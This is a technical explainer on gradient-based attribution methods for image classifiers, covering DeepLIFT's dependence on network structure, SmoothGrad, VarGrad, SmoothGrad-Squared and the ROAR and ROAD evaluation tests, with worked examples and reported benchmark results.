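When x1 is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. When x1 is below 1, both networks output 0. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, the output is 1 and the attributions are:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, -1) | (3, -1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, -0.5) | (1.5, -0.5) |
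| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, -0.5) | (2, -1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1.5, -0.5) | (1.5, -0.5) |

In network A, the outer ReLU's argument rises from -1 to 1, and its quotient of 0.5 halves the contributions of both inputs. In network B, the inner ReLU has a quotient of 2/3, which affects only x1, and the outer ReLU has a quotient of 1. RevealCancel gives both networks the same attributions, but it works neuron by neuron, so it isn't guaranteed to do so for other pairs.

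Sundararajan and colleagues make the same objection to LRP. It doesn't apply to the epsilon rule in ReLU networks if biases receive their share, because the rule then equals gradient times input. If biases receive nothing, LRP gives the same two results as Rescale. The objection applies more strongly to the rule that keeps only positive contributions (α = 1, β = 0). *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a way to rewrite an image classifier, without changing the function it computes, so that this rule assigns nearly all the attribution to parts of the image that have no connection to the output.

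### How much the objection matters

Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training from different starting points could produce different weights for the same function, and therefore different attributions without good reason. To show how a loan model treats applicants, an attribution method should give identical explanations for two models that make identical decisions. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that attributions without this property may encode unimportant details of a model's structure.

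However, many rewrites do not change the Rescale rule's scores. For example, merging two successive linear layers multiplies their weights together, which DeepLIFT would have done anyway. The scores change when the rewrite moves or replaces a nonlinear operation, as in networks A and B.

That difference can be informative to someone who wants to explain the computation. Network B subtracts 1 from x1 before comparing it with x2, so x1 contributes 3 - 1 = 2 and x2 contributes -1. Network A applies the threshold to the difference between the inputs, so both contributions shrink in magnitude. The scores reflect how each network computes its output, but a reader who doesn't know the network's structure can't tell whether a change in the scores comes from the procedure or from the function.

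Some differences in implementation are not worth explaining, though, such as the order of multiplication, which is usually arbitrary. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) considers a product of three inputs that equals 24, under the rule that splits each multiplication equally. Computed as (x1·x2)·x3, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. Computed as x1·(x2·x3), they get 12, 6 and 6. With a zero baseline, the product rule that restored completeness above gives the same numbers, while integrated gradients gives each input 8 in either order.

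Studying a network's internals also doesn't require giving up invariance for the input scores. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) defines the conductance of a hidden neuron as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it. Conductance depends on which neurons the network has, but the input attributions still depend only on the function. DeepLIFT's main advantage for this purpose is therefore speed. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) compares DeepLIFT with an efficient way of computing conductance and finds that DeepLIFT is faster and gives strong results. But the paper concludes that DeepLIFT may not always be the better choice, because it lacks the theoretical guarantees of integrated gradients.

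## SmoothGrad: averaging the gradient over random noise

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random points around the input, whereas integrated gradients averages it along the line from a baseline to the input. SmoothGrad therefore needs no baseline. Smilkov and colleagues designed it to reduce the speckle in saliency maps, which they hypothesized comes from a gradient that fluctuates sharply over tiny distances.

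The method adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient at the noisy copy, repeats this n times and averages the results:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εₖ), with k running from 1 to n

Here ∇f is the gradient and εₖ is a fresh list of random numbers, one per feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

The user has to choose σ and n. Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a percentage of the range of pixel values. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, they found that 10% to 20% gave clean maps that kept the structure of the photograph. That is a σ of roughly 25 to 51 for pixel values from 0 to 255. They also found that the best level varies from image to image. They saw little further change in the maps beyond 50 samples. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of n, so going from 50 to 200 samples only halves it. At 50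 samples, SmoothGrad takes about 50 times as much computation as a saliency map.

The formula averages signed gradients, so fluctuations in opposite directions cancel, which would not happen if it averaged absolute values. For ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues prefer to display the absolute value of the average, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one may produce gradients of opposite sign. They also cap the largest values at the 99th percentile. Without the cap, a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black, so a map's appearance depends partly on how the software displays it.

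### The visual evidence

Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so they judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, meaning the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps but tended to fail on images with a uniform background. SmoothGrad helped most on those images, but the researchers could not explain why.

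They also looked at photographs with two recognisable objects, such as a cat and a dog, and subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the two objects better than the other methods.

Since the network may not have relied on the object, the inspection supports the claim that SmoothGrad makes maps easier to read, but not that it makes them more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is a conjecture and that the noise might work in some other way, for example by affecting some textures more than others. Consistent with the conjecture, adding noise to the images during training also cleaned up the maps, and adding it both during training and when computing the maps gave the most coherent ones.

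### The gradient of a blurred function

The average has an exact meaning. Let F(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over all possible noise. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇F(x) = average of ∇f(x + ε)

With enough samples, SmoothGrad is therefore the ordinary gradient of F, which is f blurred by a Gaussian so that the value at each point becomes a weighted average of the values around it. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) states this equality as a proposition and uses it to show that the blurred function has a more continuous gradient. The equality also holds for ReLU networks, because a random point almost never lands on a kink.

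The same gradient can also be written without any derivatives of f:

∇F(x) = (1/σ²) · average of ε·f(x + ε)

In principle, one could estimate the smoothed gradient from the network's outputs alone, although this would usually take far more samples. The second formula is also the slope of the least-squares linear fit to the outputs at the noisy copies. Simonyan and colleagues had treated the gradient as the weights of a linear model tangent to f at x. SmoothGrad gives the weights of a linear model fitted to a neighbourhood of x, and σ sets the size of that neighbourhood.

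A function of one input shows the effect of the blur:

f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(20x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(20x) is a straight line with a small, fast ripple. Its slope, 1 + 2·cos(20x), swings between -1 and 3, although the output stays within 0.1 of the line. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the height of a wave sin(kx) by exp(-k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1 and k = 20, this factor is exp(-2) = 0.135, so the ripple in the slope shrinks from 2 to 0.27, and SmoothGrad stays between 0.73 and 1.27. A slower wave, sin(2x), would keep 98% of its height. SmoothGrad removes fast fluctuations and keeps slow trends, as Smilkov and colleagues intended.

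But SmoothGrad describes F, not f. At x = 0.157, the slope of f is -1, so raising the input slightly lowers the output, while SmoothGrad gives 0.73. Anyone who wants to know the effect of a very small change would get the wrong sign. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call this kind of discrepancy the explanation gap. They argue that smoothing explanations by substituting another model makes them less faithful to the original, and they measure the gap for several methods. The gap matters to someone constructing an adversarial example, but probably not to someone who wants to know which part of a photograph raises the score.

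### A series of higher derivatives

Seo and colleagues concluded in 2018 that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. They reached this conclusion by expanding the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around x. Write g for the slope of f with respect to one feature. If f has only one input, the expansion is

g(x + ε) = g + ε·g′ + ½·ε²·g″ + further terms

with g and its derivatives taken at x. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so ε and all its odd powers average to zero, while ε² averages to σ². For any number of inputs, the average is

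SmoothGrad ≈ g + (σ²/2)·Lg + (σ⁴/8)·L²g + further terms

Here L is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each feature, and L²g is the Laplacian of Lg. Seo and colleagues' theorem gives this series up to a chosen order, plus a remainder.

Since g is a derivative of f, the added terms contain the third, fifth and higher odd derivatives of f, while the Hessian cancels. The product function has constant second derivatives, so every added term is zero and SmoothGrad gives the plain gradient of (1, 2) at any noise level, apart from sampling error.

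Seo and colleagues looked for a term in the series that corresponds to smoothing and found only higher-order derivatives. They inferred that SmoothGrad's success must be related to those derivatives, and conjectured that higher-order derivatives are related to good explanations in general. They could not check the formula on a real network because there are too many derivatives to compute.

We can check this on the rippled line. Each application of L multiplies the ripple in the slope by -400, and σ²/2 is 0.005, so the first correction is -2 times the original ripple. Adding it to the ripple of 2 gives 2 - 4 = -2, which is the same size but upside down. Further corrections bring the total to 2, -0.67, 0.67, 0.13, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.27. The full series sums to exactly 2·exp(-2), or about 0.27, which is the ripple in the blurred function's slope.

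The formula is right, but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. The higher-order terms together are the smoothing, so there is no separate smoothing term. Even the first of them moves the slope towards the average of its close surroundings. It adds a little of the Laplacian, which is positive where the slope is below that average and negative where it is above. With σ = 0.02, this term alone reduces the ripple to 1.84, close to the exact value of 1.85. With σ = 0.1, it overshoots because the noise spans a large part of each wave.

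SmoothGrad depends on higher derivatives as well as the gradient at x, as Seo and colleagues say. This doesn't suggest that higher derivatives are useful explanations in themselves, because any average over a neighbourhood can be expanded in terms of them if the function is smooth enough. Seo and colleagues also prove a companion theorem for VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

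### Networks with kinks

The theorem requires f to have many continuous derivatives, which a ReLU network doesn't have. The saturating network is flat at x = (1.5, 0.5), so the gradient and every term of the series are zero. SmoothGrad gives (0.079, 0.079) there, because the noise sometimes moves the inputs into the region where they sum to less than 1 and both slopes are 1. The inputs sum to 2 at x, so the noise has to lower the sum by more than 1. With σ = 0.5 on each input, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.71, and this happens with probability 0.079.

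In a footnote, Seo and colleagues reply that general neural networks can approximate any smooth function. Their argument needs the reverse, a smooth function that approximates the given network, but such functions exist as well. One uses softplus, the approximation to the ReLU that Deng and colleagues chose:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(b·z)) / b

where a larger b, the sharpness, brings the curve closer to the ReLU. At a sharpness of 10, the output of the saturating network changes by at most 0.07 anywhere, and its SmoothGrad at x is 0.085 for each input, close to the original 0.079.

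The series still fails for the softplus network. The network's slope at x is only 0.00005, and adding the corrections one at a time gives 0.0012, 0.015, 0.13, 0.86 and 4.4, although an average of slopes between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. Further terms don't help, because the series diverges at every noise level. The theorem remains true because it includes a remainder, but here the remainder matters more than the terms before it. Two functions can have similar values and completely different higher derivatives, so approximating ReLU with softplus doesn't make the series a good description of SmoothGrad on ReLU networks. The blurring identity applies to ReLU networks without this approximation.

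The example also shows that SmoothGrad does little about saturation. Its score reflects the earlier rise only if the noise is large enough to move some copies of the input back to where the output was still rising. With σ = 0.1, the scores would be below one trillionth. Even with σ = 0.5, only about four of 50 noisy copies would land on the sloping part, and in roughly one run out of 60, none would. The score from 50 samples has a standard error of 0.038, about half the score.

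Both features get the same score because the output responds equally to either one and SmoothGrad doesn't multiply by the input. Multiplying the scores by the inputs gives 1.5·0.079 = 0.118 and 0.5·0.079 = 0.039. These have the same 3-to-1 ratio as the integrated gradients, 0.75 and 0.25, but they sum to only 0.157, while the output rose by 1. Completeness fails because SmoothGrad averages gradients at noisy points around x, not along the path from the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues showed maps with and without the multiplication, and found that the same averaging made maps from integrated gradients more coherent.

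### Softplus as a substitute for sampling

Softplus can also give nearly the same result without random samples. The slope of a ReLU, averaged over noise, is the probability that its noisy argument is positive. This probability rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the argument increases. The slope of softplus is a sigmoid, which has almost the same shape.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) prove in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that, for a one-layer network, SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples equals the gradient of the same network with softplus in place of ReLU. This holds when the noise follows a certain bell-shaped distribution that closely resembles the normal one. To match normal noise of standard deviation σ, the softplus sharpness should be about 1.74/σ. In the saturating network, the noise in the ReLU's argument has a standard deviation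 of 0.71, so the matching sharpness is 2.46. With that sharpness, the softplus slope at x is 0.079, which agrees with SmoothGrad to three decimal places.

The match is less exact in larger networks. Input noise produces more noise in the arguments of neurons with large weights than in those of neurons with small weights, so no single sharpness is right for all neurons. In later layers, the noise has also passed through other neurons and may no longer be close to normally distributed.

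An attacker can make small changes to an image that alter the heatmap but leave the prediction almost the same, because the gradient can change quickly over short distances. In experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, softplus and SmoothGrad made explanations substantially harder to manipulate, by a similar amount. Softplus needed one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needed 10 to 50. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* extends the theoretical result for SmoothGrad to arbitrary networks, provided the user calibrates the noise suitably. This robustness comes from the blur and does not show whether F resembles f closely enough for the user's purpose.

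### Which noise to add

Nothing in the blurring argument requires the noise to be normal. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, generalise SmoothGrad to other kernels, the functions that set how much weight each distance from x gets in the blur. The noise can come from one distribution while the kernel has the shape of another, provided that each gradient is weighted by the ratio of the two:

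(1/n) · Σ ∇f(x - εₖ) · φ(εₖ)/p(εₖ)

Here φ is the kernel and p is the probability density of the noise. The kernel determines the value that the average approaches as n grows, and p affects how quickly it gets there. SmoothGrad is the case where both are the same normal distribution. NoiseGrad, a method that Bykov and colleagues proposed, fits the same scheme but adds the noise to the network's weights, so it averages over similar networks and not over similar inputs. (The paper's definition requires a kernel that is zero outside a bounded region. The normal distribution is not, but the blurring identity holds for it anyway.)

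The paper compares five kernels. On ImageNet, the maps' agreement with the labelled position of the object was 0.704 for the normal kernel and between 0.675 and 0.693 for the other four, compared with 0.641 for the plain gradient. Smoothing the gradient therefore mattered more than which kernel was used. All five kernels did worse than the plain gradient on a measure of how concentrated the maps are (0.508 to 0.520, against 0.559). This disagreement between the two measures is unsurprising, because averaging removes isolated speckles but also spreads the attribution over neighbouring inputs.

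In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) show that noise can push pixel values outside the range possible in a real image, for example by taking a nearly black pixel below the minimum. In 1,000 ImageNet images with the usual noise of 20%, this happened to 12.62% of the noisy pixel values, and every image had some. Their method, AdaptGrad, sets each pixel's noise level in proportion to the pixel value's distance from the nearer end of the range. At the recommended setting, σ is this distance divided by 2.24, so at most 2.5% of a pixel's noisy values leave the range. If the range is 0 to 1, σ is 0.22 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.045 for a pixel at 0.1, while black and white pixels get no noise.

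AdaptGrad's maps were more concentrated than SmoothGrad's on all three networks tested. On VGG16, AdaptGrad scored 0.561, SmoothGrad 0.533 and the plain gradient 0.542. According to the paper, such measures assess an explanation only indirectly. Some of the difference may come from AdaptGrad adding less noise, not from keeping it within bounds. If pixel values were spread evenly over their range, its noise would average about 11% of that range, compared with 20% for SmoothGrad. Comparing AdaptGrad with SmoothGrad at 11% noise would help separate the two effects.

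Making the noise depend on the pixel also has a theoretical drawback. The shape of the blur changes with x, so AdaptGrad's result is generally not the gradient of any single blurred function. Because brightness controls how much smoothing each pixel gets, patterns in the photograph could also appear in the map, as they do with input multiplication.

### Averaging LRP maps

The same averaging works with other attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, ask how many noisy copies are needed for the average to converge. For both gradients and LRP, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of copies, with a constant that depends on how widely the scores can vary from copy to copy.

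Their bound on this range for the gradient is a product of the sizes of the weights in every layer. The bound for the LRP rule that separates positive and negative contributions doesn't depend on the weights, because the rule divides each contribution by a sum of contributions. Doubling all of a neuron's weights leaves each contribution's share of the sum unchanged. If the relevance at the output is 1, the scores under the α = 1, β = 0 rule always lie between 0 and 1.

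These bounds are too loose for choosing the number of samples. With a range of 1, they guarantee that 185 copies bring a given score within 0.1 of its limit with 95% probability. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so the average score is less than 0.00001, far smaller than the 0.1 error allowed. For α = 2, β = 1, the bound on the range is 3·4ⁿ⁻¹ for a network with n layers, or 786,432 for ten layers.

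Binder and colleagues computed two independent averages of 25, 50 or 100 maps for each of 1,000 ImageNet images on three networks, then measured the distance between the two averages. With normal noise, the median distance was about 450 to 21,000 times as large for the squared gradient as for LRP with α = 1. Most of this difference comes from the different scales of the scores. After they rescaled every averaged map to the same length, the distance for the squared gradient was 2.2 to 5.0 times that for LRP with α = 1, and 1.0 to 2.1 times that for LRP with α = 2.

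LRP averages therefore seem to settle faster, at least for α = 1, but this doesn't make them better explanations. Sixt and colleagues had found that maps from the α = 1 rule hardly change when the user asks about a different class. Maps that depend so little on the class may also change little with noise, and so need fewer samples. The paper's supplement shows that setting β too high makes LRP maps less faithful to the network's output, so users can't choose the rule by its speed of convergence alone.

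## VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared: scores from the spread of the gradient

SmoothGrad averages a feature's slopes over many noisy copies of the input, which hides how much the slopes vary between copies. VarGrad, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, scores each feature by this spread. SmoothGrad-Squared combines the spread with the average.

### Three summaries of the same slopes

For one feature, let gₖ be its slope at the k-th noisy copy, and let m be the average of the n slopes, which is the SmoothGrad score. The other two scores are

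VarGrad = (1/n) · Σ (gₖ - m)²

SmoothGrad-Squared = (1/n) · Σ gₖ²

Expanding the square in the first formula gives gₖ² - 2m·gₖ + m². Since the gₖ average to m, the last two terms average to -2m² + m² = -m². VarGrad is therefore SmoothGrad-Squared minus m², or

SmoothGrad-Squared = SmoothGrad² + VarGrad

Suppose one pixel has a slope of 2 at every noisy copy, while another pixel's slope is 3 at half of the copies and -3 at the other half. SmoothGrad gives them scores of 2 and 0, VarGrad 0 and 9, and SmoothGrad-Squared 4 and 9. The second pixel's slope is large at every copy but averages to zero, so SmoothGrad ranks it below the first pixel, while VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared rank it above.

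SmoothGrad-Squared was never published as a method of its own. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that it was the default in the open-source code for SmoothGrad, so some maps labelled SmoothGrad may have been SmoothGrad-Squared. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines SmoothGrad-Squared differently, as the square of the average slope, which is 4 and 0 for the two pixels. That version ranks features exactly as the absolute value of SmoothGrad does, because positive and negative slopes cancel before the squaring.

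### Second derivatives in the variance

VarGrad has a simple formula for quadratic functions, because their second derivatives are the same everywhere. If gᵢ is the slope of feature i at x, its slope at the noisy copy x + ε is

gᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ·εⱼ

where the Hᵢⱼ are the entries in feature i's row of the Hessian. The constant gᵢ shifts every sample equally and doesn't affect the variance. The noise values are independent and each has variance σ², so with enough samples

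VarGrad for feature i = σ² · Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ²

The gradient at x does not appear in the VarGrad score. In the product function, the rows of the Hessian are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so both features score σ², although their slopes are 1 and 2. With σ = 0.5, VarGrad gives (0.25, 0.25) and SmoothGrad-Squared gives (1.25, 4.25). In a linear model the Hessian is zero, so VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero. In the earlier investor example, both investments would appear irrelevant.

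In their second theorem, Seo and colleagues extend the formula to other functions that meet the smoothness condition of their SmoothGrad theorem. They write VarGrad as a series whose first term is the quadratic formula. Later terms contain squares of third and higher derivatives of f, multiplied by higher powers of σ. Because no term contains a first derivative, they conclude that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and unrelated to the saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* repeat the claim of independence.

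The claim is true in a narrow sense, because adding 100·x1 to any function raises the slope along x1 by 100 everywhere and leaves VarGrad unchanged. But the weights that make a slope steep can also make it vary more. If the weight on x1 in the saturating network were 3, the slope along x1 would switch between 3 and 0 while the slope along x2 switched between 1 and 0, so x1's VarGrad score would be nine times that of x2. VarGrad may well therefore highlight many of the same features as the gradient, even though the gradient at x doesn't appear in its formula.

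In the saturating network with σ = 0.5, as in the SmoothGrad example, the slope for each feature at a noisy copy is 1 with probability 0.079 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is therefore 0.079·0.921 = 0.072, but the series again predicts zero. SmoothGrad-Squared gives 0.079, the same as SmoothGrad, because squaring doesn't change 0 or 1.

The series also has an error that affects even smooth functions. The proof splits the variance into contributions from ε, ε², ε³ and so on, plus the covariances between them. It includes the covariances between odd and even powers, which are zero, but omits those between two odd powers or two even powers, which generally aren't. On the rippled line x + 0.1·sin(20x), at x = 0.0785 with σ = 0.02, the true variance of the slope is 0.548. The series starts at 0.64 and rises to 0.647, and it can't decrease because all its terms are squares. The missing covariance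 between ε and ε³ contributes about -0.10, nearly all of the difference. The theorem is therefore reliable only for its leading term.

### What a high score means

Sarpong and Commey describe VarGrad as highlighting features whose gradient is locally unstable. A high score means the feature's slope changes a lot within the range of the noise, and doesn't indicate whether the feature raised or lowered the output. SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred function, but VarGrad does not, although Sarpong and Commey describe both methods this way. For the product function, the blurred gradient is (1, 2), while VarGrad gives both features the same score.

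SmoothGrad-Squared is easier to interpret because it measures how strongly the output responds to a pixel near x, whether the output rises or falls. Changing the pixel by a small amount δ in a noisy copy changes the output by about δ·gₖ, so δ² times the score is approximately the average squared change.

Neither method keeps the gradient's sign or satisfies completeness, which requires the scores to sum to f(x) - f(x0). Doubling f doubles this difference but quadruples every variance and mean square. On the saturating network, the two VarGrad scores sum to 0.145 at σ = 0.5, while the output rises by 1.

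Users can also apply these summaries to other attribution methods by computing the attribution, instead of the gradient, at each noisy copy. If the method multiplies by the input, the noise then affects the multiplier as well as the slope. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, integrated gradients at a noisy copy gives wᵢ·(xᵢ + εᵢ - x0ᵢ), which has variance wᵢ²·σ². Features that all scored zero under VarGrad of the gradient now rank by the size of their weights.

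A variance is also harder to estimate than an average. If the slopes are normally distributed, the standard error of VarGrad is about 38% of the score with 15 samples and 20% with 50.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared the stability of attribution methods on several image classifiers. On a measure where higher values mean less stable maps, VarGrad scored 0.86 for the vision transformer PVT-v2 and 73.5 for another, Swin-B. The Swin-B score is an average from a single run, and a few images with extreme gradient variance dominated it. Swin-B divides an image into windows with hard boundaries, and the paper suggests that noise may push information across them, but it did not test this.

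### The remove-and-retrain test

VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared owe much of their reputation to ROAR (remove and retrain), a test by Hooker and colleagues. ROAR replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest in each training and test image with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images and measures its accuracy on the modified test images. If the method found the informative pixels, the accuracy should be low.

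The researchers retrain the network to separate two possible causes of a drop in accuracy: the removed pixels were informative, or the network was not trained on images with grey patches. When 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were removed at random, the accuracy of an existing network fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the existing network had not been trained on such images.

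Hooker and colleagues first checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which placed the informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

The main experiment used three image datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). It tested 18 attribution methods at five removal levels from 10% to 90%, with five ResNet-50 networks trained for each combination. The base methods were the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Each noise-based method used 15 samples.

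The table shows accuracy in per cent on Birdsnap and Food-101 after removing the top-ranked 90% of pixels. Lower is better. "Alone" means the base method without noise. A random ranking gave 38.12 on Birdsnap and 68.37 on Food-101, and the unmodified images gave 66.65 and 84.54.

| Dataset | Base method | Alone | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | Gradient | 56.08 | 65.02 | 12.40 | 9.23 |
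| Birdsnap | Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 64.54 | 14.93 | 16.43 |
| Birdsnap | Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 47.71 | 5.21 | 5.20 |
| Food-101 | Gradient | 78.36 | 83.14 | 8.34 | 15.69 |
| Food-101 | Integrated gradients | 80.87 | 82.90 | 27.81 | 25.15 |
| Food-101 | Guided backpropagation | 75.69 | 69.19 | 24.95 | 23.88 |

The base methods and plain SmoothGrad did worse than the random ranking in every row, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where accuracy was 66.75% for the gradient and 68.20% for integrated gradients, compared with 11.09% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% for VarGrad, both applied to the gradient. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, scored 65.94%, slightly better than either base method.

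Hooker and colleagues write that the base methods did worse than a random ranking at every removal level. Their results include a few exceptions for guided backpropagation, such as 58.47% against 60.11% for the random ranking on Birdsnap with 10% removed. The gradient and integrated gradients never beat the random ranking.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad gave similar results, as expected from the identity when SmoothGrad's average is small. Hooker and colleagues found that the mean gradient appeared to be much smaller than the mean squared gradient for many images. They also noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more widely scattered pixels, but they left the reason to future work.

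### What squaring alone achieves

Part of the gap comes from the sign of the scores. ROAR removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest, so a pixel with a strongly negative slope counts as the least important. Squaring the scores before ranking them moves such pixels to the top, just as taking absolute values would. Hooker and colleagues found that with this change alone, all three base methods did slightly better than random. Guided backpropagation especially benefited, improving by 8.43% at the highest removal level.

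Another test in the same paper, which keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, supports this explanation. On Birdsnap, networks trained on the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest reached 64.64% accuracy. Networks trained on the lowest-ranked 10%, which is what remains after removing the top 90%, reached 65.02%. A random 10% gives only about 38%. Both ends of the signed ranking were therefore about equally useful to a new network, as one would expect if strong negative slopes matter as much as strong positive ones. With VarGrad, the highest-ranked 10% gave 55.03% and the lowest-ranked 10% gave 9.23%.

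The poor result for plain SmoothGrad is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because it applies to a ranking by signed scores, while Smilkov and colleagues usually display absolute values for photographs.

Squaring alone doesn't explain the rest of the gap, since squared base methods only slightly beat the random ranking. The large improvement requires both squaring and averaging, in that order, so that slopes of opposite sign can't cancel. Calling it an improvement also assumes that ROAR is a valid measure of attribution quality.

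### Information in the shape of the holes

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The retrained network differs from the one the method explained, and may learn to use features that the original ignored. Images also contain redundant information, so accuracy may not drop until every copy of it is removed.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identified another problem. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method will remove the object, but this leaves a grey patch on the same side. The retrained network can learn to use the patch instead, so accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score.

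They measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, by training a network only on the masks, which are black-and-white images showing the pixels a method would remove. Accuracy reached almost 80% with masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, compared with about 85% for full photographs. The networks in the Birdsnap results may therefore have used the shape of the remaining area as well as its pixels, which is a second explanation for why both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking looked so informative.

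Rong and colleagues hide the shape by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, where direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, this produces a system of equations that a computer can solve quickly. They add a little random noise so that the network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

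The new filling changed the order of the methods. The table ranks four versions of integrated gradients from best to worst, all with retraining.

| Filling | Pixels removed first | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | Most important | Plain, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad |
| Average colour | Least important | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
| Neighbours | Either | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

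With the average colour, SmoothGrad came last in one order of removal and first in the other. With neighbour filling, it came first in both and VarGrad came last in both. The correlation between the two orders' rankings of eight methods rose from -0.01 to 0.61. However, SmoothGrad-Squared applied to guided backpropagation remained among the best methods. Plain integrated gradients beat VarGrad in the first row, which uses the original ROAR procedure, so Hooker and colleagues' result didn't fully hold on CIFAR-10 even before the correction.

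Neighbour filling also made retraining almost unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the result ROAD (remove and debias). It took about 33 seconds per method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another remedy, Eval-X, which trains the test network on images with about half of their pixels removed at random. Because the random holes are unrelated to the class, this training doesn't teach the network to predict the class from their shape.

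### A preference for blurry maps

Hiding the shape of the holes doesn't remove every bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, another dataset of bird photographs, neither of which uses any information about the network. Removing 90% of the pixels at random left an accuracy of 61.95%, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left 5.33%. A scattered pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so a network can do without it, but a large rectangle can remove the whole bird.

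ROAR therefore favours methods that mark compact areas. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which is a better score in ROAR, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, three removal levels and nine kinds of map, including VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. In ROAD, it did so in 78 of 81. A blur that uses only the map can't add information about the network, so it shouldn't improve the score of a test that measures such information.

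They also give a small example in which a map with no information about the network gets a better ROAR score. An input has two random bits, and the label is always the first. Some networks rely on the first bit and others on the second, and the original map correctly marks the one that each network uses. A second map marks the first bit for every network. Removing that bit always destroys the information about the label, so the second map scores better, although it is useless for explaining any particular network.

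*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported the effect. In its ROAR test on CIFAR-10, the paper's own method scored slightly below two others but matched them once its maps were smoothed. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did poorly, because accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed.

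Song and colleagues found that, across methods, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal level. This casts doubt on how much of VarGrad's success came from finding the pixels the network used. On Birdsnap, removing the pixels ranked highest by VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared left accuracies of 5% to 16%, no better than removing a random rectangle did on CUB-200. The datasets and training differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that removing a compact region can greatly reduce accuracy even when the region is chosen without using the network.

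Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside their ROAR scores, and don't advise abandoning ROAR. For VarGrad, a random map with the same smoothness would be a stricter control than the scattered pixels Hooker and colleagues used.

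## Methods that compute second derivatives openly

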